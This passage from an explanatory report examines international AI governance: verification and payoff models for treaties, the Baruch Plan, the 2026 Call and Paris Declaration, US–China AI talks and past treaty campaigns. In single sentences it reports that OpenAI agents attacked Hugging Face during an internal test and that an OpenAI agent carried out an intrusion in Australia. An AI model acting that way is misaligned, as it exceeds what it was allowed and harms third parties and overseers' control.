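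These methods suit large data centers much better than weapons, so an agreement on AI training could be checkable even if one on AI-guided drones is not. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement even under pessimistic assumptions, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

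### How good the checks must be

Checks don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose two states agree to restrain their AI development. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. If one state detects the other cheating, both race. If *p* is the chance of detection, a state that cheats can expect 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so cheating is the better choice only if *p* is below one third.

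The result depends heavily on the payoffs:

| Change to the example | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Racing alone is worth 10 | 78% |
| Both racing is worth 2 | 50% |
| Both racing is worth −10, because it risks catastrophe | 7% |
| Racing alone is worth 3 or less | Cheating never pays |

In general, the required chance of detection is (solo race − agreement) ÷ (solo race − joint race). People who share President Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence wins would put a high value on racing alone and want nearly perfect checks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race would be so dangerous for everybody that even far from perfect checks could support cooperation. The two states may also see the danger differently, and the agreement has to deter the one that is more tempted to cheat.

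The last row of the table covers rules a state would want to keep anyway. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues for such rules in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks a pause would collapse because rivals can't confirm that the others are pausing. He prefers requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force, because an army whose machines escalate a war without permission endangers itself first. Such rules could survive with little checking, but they would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous model.

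Checks must also be quick. The example assumes that a detected cheat gains nothing from its head start. If detection came late enough for the cheat to keep a benefit of 2.5, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 33 to 67 percent. If it kept 3 or more, even certain detection would not deter it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how checking compliance gets harder during a pause. Two countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centers, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The follower, which begins six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but fewer than 6 if it cheated after two years. Inspectors would have less time to catch cheating, and watching closely enough would cost more. After nearly 19 months, the checks would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving their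 cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan invented the payoffs and took several other numbers from a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. Still, the model suggests that a long pause should also limit new data centers.

False alarms matter too, because in the example an accusation starts a race. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 10 percent of the time, the benefit of honesty would fall from 3 to 2.8, and the required chance of detection would rise to 40 percent. Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 87 percent assumes a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors who judged a hundred honest data centers every day would get about 36 false alarms a year. Inspectors should therefore follow up a suspicious reading with a visit before making an accusation.

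### What a trial would have to show

Nobody knows how likely these methods are to detect violations, because nobody has tried them at full scale against a skilled opponent. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects in which experts try to defeat the checks, and Belfield suggests trial inspections of data centers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that governments can practice on export controls, which smugglers already try to evade.

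A useful trial would need two friendly governments and real data centers. On some days, chosen at random, a team in the host country would run forbidden training and try to hide it. On other days it would do ordinary work. A visiting team from the other country would get only the meters, records and visits that a treaty allowed, and some of its members would try to use that access to steal secrets. Both governments would then publish how many forbidden runs the visitors caught, how soon, how often they raised a false alarm, and how much extra compute the hiding took.

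The same trial should include a search, in which the host installs groups of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips at secret locations and the visitors look for them with satellites, electricity records and sales data. If the visitors found about 80 percent of the sites within weeks, the checks would deter even the state in the example that valued racing alone at 10. If they found 5 percent, the checks would not deter even a state that thought a race would be a catastrophe.

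Such a rehearsal has a precedent. From 2007, Britain and Norway practiced verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. In one exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the state with secrets to protect, and Britain played the inspectors.

A trial between friendly countries can't show what a major power could hide with the help of its intelligence services, so a success would not prove that the checks would work between rivals. A failure would be more conclusive, because inspectors who could not find a thousand chips in a friendly country would have little chance of finding them in a hostile one.

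## Must the United States and China join?

An agency meant to restrain the most dangerous AI projects has to cover the places where companies run them, though two friendly governments could test inspections. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so MIRI would begin with the United States and China. The UN begins with all 193 of its members, and Robert Trager would begin with whichever governments are willing.

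In the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Joris de Mooij, who wrote the center's account, described governments working at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes.

### The Baruch Plan

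One famous attempt to start with the strongest states failed. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on eliminating atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare the American position. The committee took its ideas from a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the group's ideas.

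The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspections would not work if countries kept their own nuclear plants. The same mines and plants can supply both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions, and the government would have every reason to evade them. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mining and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do safer work, such as making isotopes for medicine, under license. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize an international plant, and other countries would notice.

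President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick." Baruch kept the authority but added punishment for any state that broke the agreement, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

The order of the plan's steps mattered as much as the veto. The plan Baruch presented on June 14 would have introduced controls in stages, starting with a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working, and the plan set no date for that. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign officials and give up its own secret bomb program while the Americans still had the bomb.

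Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He refused to give up the veto because the United States could count on a majority in the UN in 1946. On July 1 the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

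Historians disagree about who, if anyone, wrecked the plan. Acheson thought Baruch's language on punishment was almost certain to prevent Soviet agreement. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required, so better wording would not have helped. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin would have wanted a bomb of his own even if the Americans had been more open with him. Historians also disagree about how seriously Washington meant the offer. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Some read this as ordinary prudence, and others as a sign that he expected to keep the atomic monopoly.

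A freeze on frontier AI would revive part of the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, because China would have to agree to stay second and let foreigners inspect its data centers. But a freeze could bind both countries on the same day, whereas Baruch would have let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. MIRI's draft treaty also gives each country a veto. This would have satisfied Gromyko, but Baruch's worry would remain, because a violator could use its veto to protect itself.

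The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with agreements that required less of each side. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. That summer they and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and more than a hundred countries soon signed it. The treaty did not require either country to give up any warheads. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere.

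### How a coalition can grow

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began with 24 countries and now includes every UN member. It could not take effect until countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls had ratified it, so the coalition was large from the start.

Members also agreed to limit trade with non-members. A year after the treaty took effect, they had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. Later rules banned exports to those countries and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such trade restrictions create a tipping point, because once enough countries have joined, the rest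 do better by joining too.

A simple example has the same tipping point. Suppose a state that stays out of an AI coalition gains 5 units, because its companies can skip the safety tests, but loses 20 times the coalition's share of its trade. A state that does 10 percent of its trade with members loses 20 × 0.10 = 2, so it stays out. At 25 percent the loss equals the gain, and above that the state is better off joining.

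Each new member raises the share for everyone still outside:

| State | Trade with the founders | After A joins | After B joins | After C joins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | | | | Joins first |
| B | 20% | 30% | | | Joins second |
| C | 15% | 20% | 28% | | Joins third |
| D | 10% | 14% | 17% | 20% | Stays out |

If A had done only 24 percent of its trade with the founders, none of the four would have joined. A coalition's growth therefore depends heavily on who founds it, and a coalition of distant countries that trade little with their neighbors may never attract other members.

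The threshold also depends on what a state gains by staying out. If a leading AI power values its freedom at 15, the coalition needs 75 percent of its trade. If it values that freedom at more than 20, no share is enough. President Trump's view of the AI race implies a very high value. He could also punish countries that joined. If the United States imposed the same kind of cost on members, a state that does 40 percent of its trade with the coalition and 30 percent with the United States would stay out. It would end up with 5 − 8 = −3 outside the coalition and −6 inside it.

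The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, depended on more than trade limits. China and India held back because replacing the chemicals would be expensive. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones pay. The United States, one of the largest producers, had pushed for the treaty from the start, and the American company DuPont was already working on substitutes. The treaty is good evidence that leading producers and their allies can draw in other countries, but much weaker evidence that a group without the leading producers could get them to join.

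### The Finland–Norway call

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) during the UN General Assembly. The leaders who signed it made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
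- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

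The third demand is only for states to explore creating an agency, though the agency it describes would have more power than any existing AI body. The signatories also did not call for a slowdown or promise to act without the others.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks of AI cross borders and that countries must keep finding practical ways to involve more states, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

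The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call at its launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). It remains open to other leaders. Its clearest follow-up came seven weeks later, when Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris that cited the Call as groundwork.

### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online on November 9, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Stubb took part by video. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, holding everyone who develops AI responsible according to their role, and sharing warnings about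 serious incidents.

Some of the details go further than the Call. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. They would publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common format. The companies' shutdown plans would also cover training and internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

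The Call had proposed exploring a new international body with power to enable verification. The governments and companies that signed in Paris were more cautious. They left oversight to national authorities, and on incidents they agreed to look into "whether a cooperation mechanism would help." The French AI safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

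Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of them had signed the Call, and 15 other countries that had signed the Call, including Germany, Singapore and Australia, did not sign. Nine companies also signed, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not, though all four had signed the White House accord in September. The coalition lacked the two leading powers and many of the most important companies, and its membership was not yet settled.

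### Britain's year at the G20

Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the UN that he would work toward "a single set of global principles and standards," according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that Britain should promote cooperation among middle powers, which are states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI.

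Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave more detail to a committee of MPs on November 30. He called the planned pact the "Manchester Compact." A summit on November 27–28, 2027, is meant to agree it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

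Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute's researchers were highly uncertain, but believed that on the present course AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham said AI might soon build better AI with little or no human involvement. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

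*King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that British ministers also speak of a regulatory "coalition of the willing," which is a different plan from a G20 compact. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so any of them could weaken the text. A coalition of the willing could keep independent checks but would lack the governments whose companies most need checking. Trump has dismissed international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States already has one, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

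### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began with a channel for discussing accidents. Their trade teams met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, just before Xi Jinping's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also took charge of an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

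After Trump and Xi met on September 24, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither side accepted a limit on its AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI must always stay under human control.

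Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent named subjects for later talks, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Washington and Moscow cooperated on similar grounds in the 1960s, when both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, showing that rivals can share an interest in restraining others long before they agree to limits on themselves.

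On November 19 the two presidents met for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider understanding on AI safety, but the military rule is the part Bessent spelled out.

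The rule is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Muhammad Amir thinks states will keep this sort of rule with little checking. But its effect depends largely on what counts as a "major" action and how much a human has to do, and it does not cover the training of frontier models.

The two countries kept competing despite the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said the military agreement had nothing to do with that competition, which may be why the two sides could reach it.

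The arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and new chip restrictions and changed politics in Washington could strain relations, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Still, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit's working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue an important path toward global governance of AI but wants the UN at the center, so Beijing is not offering the dialogue as a substitute for wider talks.

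### What a coalition can do without them

A coalition can already test models. Britain's institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million. If members pooled their evaluators and accepted one another's results, a country such as Kenya or Latvia could assess a model without building its own laboratory. But companies can refuse to give evaluators access to their newest models.

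The coalition could insist on tests by using market access as leverage, as LaForge and Orr propose. A company might leave one small market to avoid a test, but it would be more reluctant to leave Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia together.

The legal scholar Judit Bayer has suggested another point of control, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to frontier models. Her *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026) calls for a body led by the European Union to license them. Licensed interfaces might share an internet domain ending, ".aiapi." The proposal would make it easier to trace the use of a model without relying on military or economic threats between states, but it would do little about models that people run on their own computers.

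Members can also share incident reports. The OpenAI agent's June intrusion in Australia became public only in September. If a dozen governments made prompt reporting a condition of selling AI, each would learn of an attack on any of them, even if the US government did not disclose it. The reports would also give a future agency a record of past incidents.

All of these measures work best on products. The danger Burnham described, in which AI builds better AI, would arise inside a laboratory before there was anything to sell. A company in California or Hangzhou could withhold its strongest model from every market and still use it for research. A coalition could learn about this from a whistleblower, but it could not send inspectors or order the company to stop. It also could not verify a pause or reassure either leading power that the other had stopped.

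The coalition's strongest tool against a laboratory is control over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. But The National reports that a proposed American measure to further restrict China's access to chips already faces opposition in the Netherlands. A Dutch threat to cut off the United States would be even less credible than a threat to cut off China.

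A coalition without the United States and China can regulate the release and use of frontier AI in its member countries and develop the tests that a larger agreement would need. States made the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons without the strongest military powers. For AI, rules on release and reporting could work with only some countries, but a limit on development has to include the United States and China, which lead it.

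### What would settle the question

The first evidence will come in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again and Burnham is due to present his ideas. The British standards will have moved beyond discussion if American or Chinese officials agree to try them on a real model. The incident channel will deserve more credit if one government uses it to warn the other about an accident before it becomes public.

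A coalition of middle powers could best test its strength by barring a model, such as a new American system, until independent evaluators had tested it. If the company submitted to the tests and sold the tested version everywhere, the members would have shown that they can set rules for release without Washington. If the company kept the model out of their markets, or if American tariffs made them back down, they would have learned that they need at least one of the United States and China.

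The Manchester summit in November 2027 will test the other approach. If the United States and China signed a compact that kept independent verification, it would be the strongest sign yet that a worldwide agency is possible. If they would sign only after Britain removed verification, Burnham would have to choose between weakening the compact and going ahead without them. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a coalition that waited for a different American president would wait more than a year after the summit.

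## What earlier public campaigns for treaties achieved

None of the leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has promised to found an AI agency, but campaigners hope that public pressure can persuade governments to create one. Since 1945, citizens have pressed for treaties on nuclear weapons, landmines and war crimes, and several times they got one. It is hard to say how much the campaigns contributed, because a war or a near disaster was often also pushing governments toward a treaty.

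### The atomic scientists of 1945–46

Some physicists tried to restrain nuclear research before anyone had built a bomb. In early 1939, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard feared that a chain reaction would be dangerous in the hands of certain governments. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts that other physicists disagreed, and that they published the results showing a chain reaction was possible that spring.

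After Hiroshima, scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy at home and an international body to control it abroad. The War Department was backing a bill that would have let military officers hold the top posts in a new atomic energy commission and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed a federation, opened an office in Washington, and took turns briefing members of Congress and reporters. Unions, churches and women's groups joined their campaign.

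Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945, and President Truman came to support it. When a Senate committee voted in March 1946 to give a military board wide powers over the commission, many people wrote letters in protest, and the senators backed down. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August, which put five civilians in charge.

The scientists had knowledge that few politicians shared, and civilian control also suited President Truman, who wanted to make decisions about the bomb himself. But the scientists' victory was only partial. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the supporters of secrecy, and the act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

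The scientists' campaign failed abroad. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure with Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, according to the Wilson Center. If he is right, the campaign helped bring about the American offer, but it had no way to make Stalin accept it, because he did not answer to a legislature that scientists could lobby.

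### The campaign against nuclear testing

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. All 23 men aboard fell ill and one died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. Parents elsewhere soon worried about fallout too, as strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, turned up in milk. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them.

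The American chemist Linus Pauling turned this worry into a petition by scientists, quoted in Ynetnews' *The scientist who tried to save the world*. The scientists argued that every test harmed people's health and future generations, and that states could still agree to control the weapons while only three powers had them. People who want limits on AI make a similar argument about the small number of companies developing the most advanced systems.

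Pauling presented 9,235 signatures to the United Nations in January 1958, according to the National Library of Medicine. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 13. januar 1958* gives the more familiar figure of over 11,000, from 49 countries and including 36 Nobel laureates. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Pauling recalled submitting about 9,000 names and eventually reaching about 13,000. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who were "out of their own field of competence," and Pauling had to give up the chairmanship of his division at Caltech.

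Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped persuade Adlai Stevenson to campaign against nuclear testing in the 1956 presidential election, which Stevenson lost. In 1957 Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which began with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, whose country belonged to neither Cold War bloc, also called for an end to testing.

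The campaign's first result came in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had warned Eisenhower that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains," according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023). His warning is strong evidence that the campaign had an effect, because Dulles was no pacifist and still weighed public opinion against military gains. But the military also had less to lose by then, since all three countries had rushed through many tests before the pause.

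The pause in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in 1961 and the others followed. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a report by the American defense research group CNA, lists doubts about verification and pressure inside the United States to resume testing among the strains on the talks. President Kennedy, unsettled by the renewed protests, waited eight months before testing in the atmosphere, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*.

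The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Cousins was about to visit Moscow for Pope John XXIII, and Kennedy asked him to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the president wanted a test ban. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how the talks nearly failed in early 1963. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, believing this would satisfy Washington, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Cousins returned in April and talked with Khrushchev for six hours until Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins also proposed and helped draft Kennedy's June 10 speech announcing new talks.

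The negotiators finished the treaty in July by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Cousins then ran the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Accounts differ on how much credit the campaign deserves for the test ban. According to Abrams's *Linus Pauling* (2000), Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Nobel committee, gave Pauling much of the credit when he presented him with the Peace Prize in December 1963. Wittner gives more to Cousins, though his account of the private talks rests partly on Cousins's own memoir. James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) offers an explanation that hardly depends on either man. It follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in treating the test ban as part of a settlement over Germany. Moscow feared a West German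 bomb, which would be much harder to develop without atmospheric tests. In return for the ban, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. On this view, Kennedy could make the bargain only because failure in Cuba had convinced Khrushchev that confrontation was not working.

These explanations are compatible. Public fear of fallout explains why the superpowers were discussing tests at all, and the superpowers' interests explain why the treaty came in 1963. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, based on his studies of several American protest movements. He found that protest put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, on the agenda and could help win ratification, but had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began.

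The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s fits that pattern. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time. That never happened, but the movement pushed President Reagan into arms talks earlier than he had planned. Knopf, who had joined the movement's protests as a student, began his research to find out whether they had made any difference.

Success also weakened the movement against testing. Nuclear powers kept testing underground, where fallout no longer frightened the public. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes between 1963 and 1980, describes how public involvement in the issue of nuclear weapons fell very low after the Senate vote. Cousins had seen the test ban as the start of disarmament, but the people he needed for the next step were no longer active.

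### Landmines

The campaign against antipersonnel mines began in 1992, when six organizations that worked with war victims, refugees and veterans founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They wanted a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading the mines, and money to clear them and help survivors. Hundreds of other groups joined, and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned alongside them.

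Governments first took up landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to come back within 14 months and sign a full ban. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the negotiations in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

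The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and withdrew from the talks when the other delegations refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

Campaigners supplied facts about minefields that many foreign ministries lacked, and survivors who had lost limbs met the delegates. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997, and pictures of her visit went around the world. But the campaign was also easier because most countries lost little by giving up the mines. The Cold War was over, and a group of military experts convened by the Red Cross had concluded that the mines' limited military value did not justify the harm they did to civilians.

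### The International Criminal Court

The campaign for an International Criminal Court is the most useful precedent for an AI agency, because it ended with a standing body with its own staff, budget and powers. A few dozen organizations formed a coalition in 1995 to press for a permanent court that could try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. By the time governments met in Rome in June 1998, the coalition had about 800 members.

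The main dispute was over the court's independence. Several permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council to control which cases the court could take. About 60 "like-minded" governments, including Canada and Germany, wanted a prosecutor who could open cases without the Council's permission. The coalition provided legal experts to small delegations and kept a running count of each government's position, which showed hesitant delegations that most states wanted an independent prosecutor. The final text lets the prosecutor open an investigation with the approval of judges, though the Council can suspend a case for a year at a time.

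Governments adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted no. The court opened in 2002, after 60 countries had ratified the statute.

Campaigners for the International Criminal Court could build on two temporary tribunals. The Security Council had set these up for Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, after massacres that outside governments had failed to stop. The tribunals showed that an international court could work and gave diplomats and lawyers a model to copy.

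### The nuclear weapons ban of 2017

Doctors who opposed nuclear weapons launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in Australia in 2007. They demanded a treaty banning the weapons, as earlier treaties had banned chemical and biological weapons. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, where survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described what they had seen. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states approved the treaty, and the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize later that year.

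All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 UN talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it did so because more than 40,000 citizens had petitioned its parliament for a national ban. Its alliance commitments then led it to cast the only vote against the treaty.

This treaty came about without a sudden crisis. Many governments were frustrated that the nuclear powers had done so little to honor their disarmament pledge in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Knopf notes that supporters knew no nuclear-armed state would join. They hoped to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons.

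### The method, and the states that stayed out

The campaigns to ban landmines, create the court and ban nuclear weapons worked in much the same way. They found friendly governments, moved the decision to a forum where no single state could block it, and gave diplomats evidence from people who knew the harm directly. The campaigns against mines and nuclear weapons relied heavily on survivors, while the court's supporters relied more on lawyers. Laura Reed, reflecting on her own work in the field, treats the partnership between humanitarian groups and states as an exception. In the pattern she considers usual, antinuclear activists changed the political climate and governments made the agreements.

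These campaigns got treaties partly by going ahead without the states that objected most. The United States, Russia, China and India are outside all three treaties. Supporters hope that the member states will then shame or pressure the others. According to Stern's 2021 article *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, this had largely worked for antipersonnel mines.

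Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which examines the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court, argues that a treaty can change the standards by which governments judge states that never joined. American forces used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and the legal trade in them nearly disappeared. Recorded casualties worldwide fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

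The gains have proved fragile. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and casualties have risen again. In 2025, five members that border Russia began to withdraw from the treaty: Poland, the three Baltic states, and Finland, whose president later launched the Call on AI.

The record of the International Criminal Court is also mixed. The United States pressed other countries to sign agreements never to hand Americans over to it. Judith Kelley found in a 2007 study that many governments refused, partly because they valued the court and the commitments they had made to it. American support for the court has depended largely on whom it was investigating. The United States let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court in 2005, but two decades later it imposed sanctions on the court's judges.

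The nuclear ban has so far shown little sign of changing the behavior of nuclear-armed states, which are still modernizing their arsenals. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature they found that might make treaties more effective. Precedent would therefore count against a campaign for an AI treaty without penalties.

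### Killer robots

The campaign most like the one for an AI agency is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of nongovernmental groups that began in 2013. It wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The treaty would ban those that work without meaningful human control or target people, and regulate the rest. The campaign's allies include the Red Cross, the pope and the UN secretary-general. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favor of negotiating a treaty.

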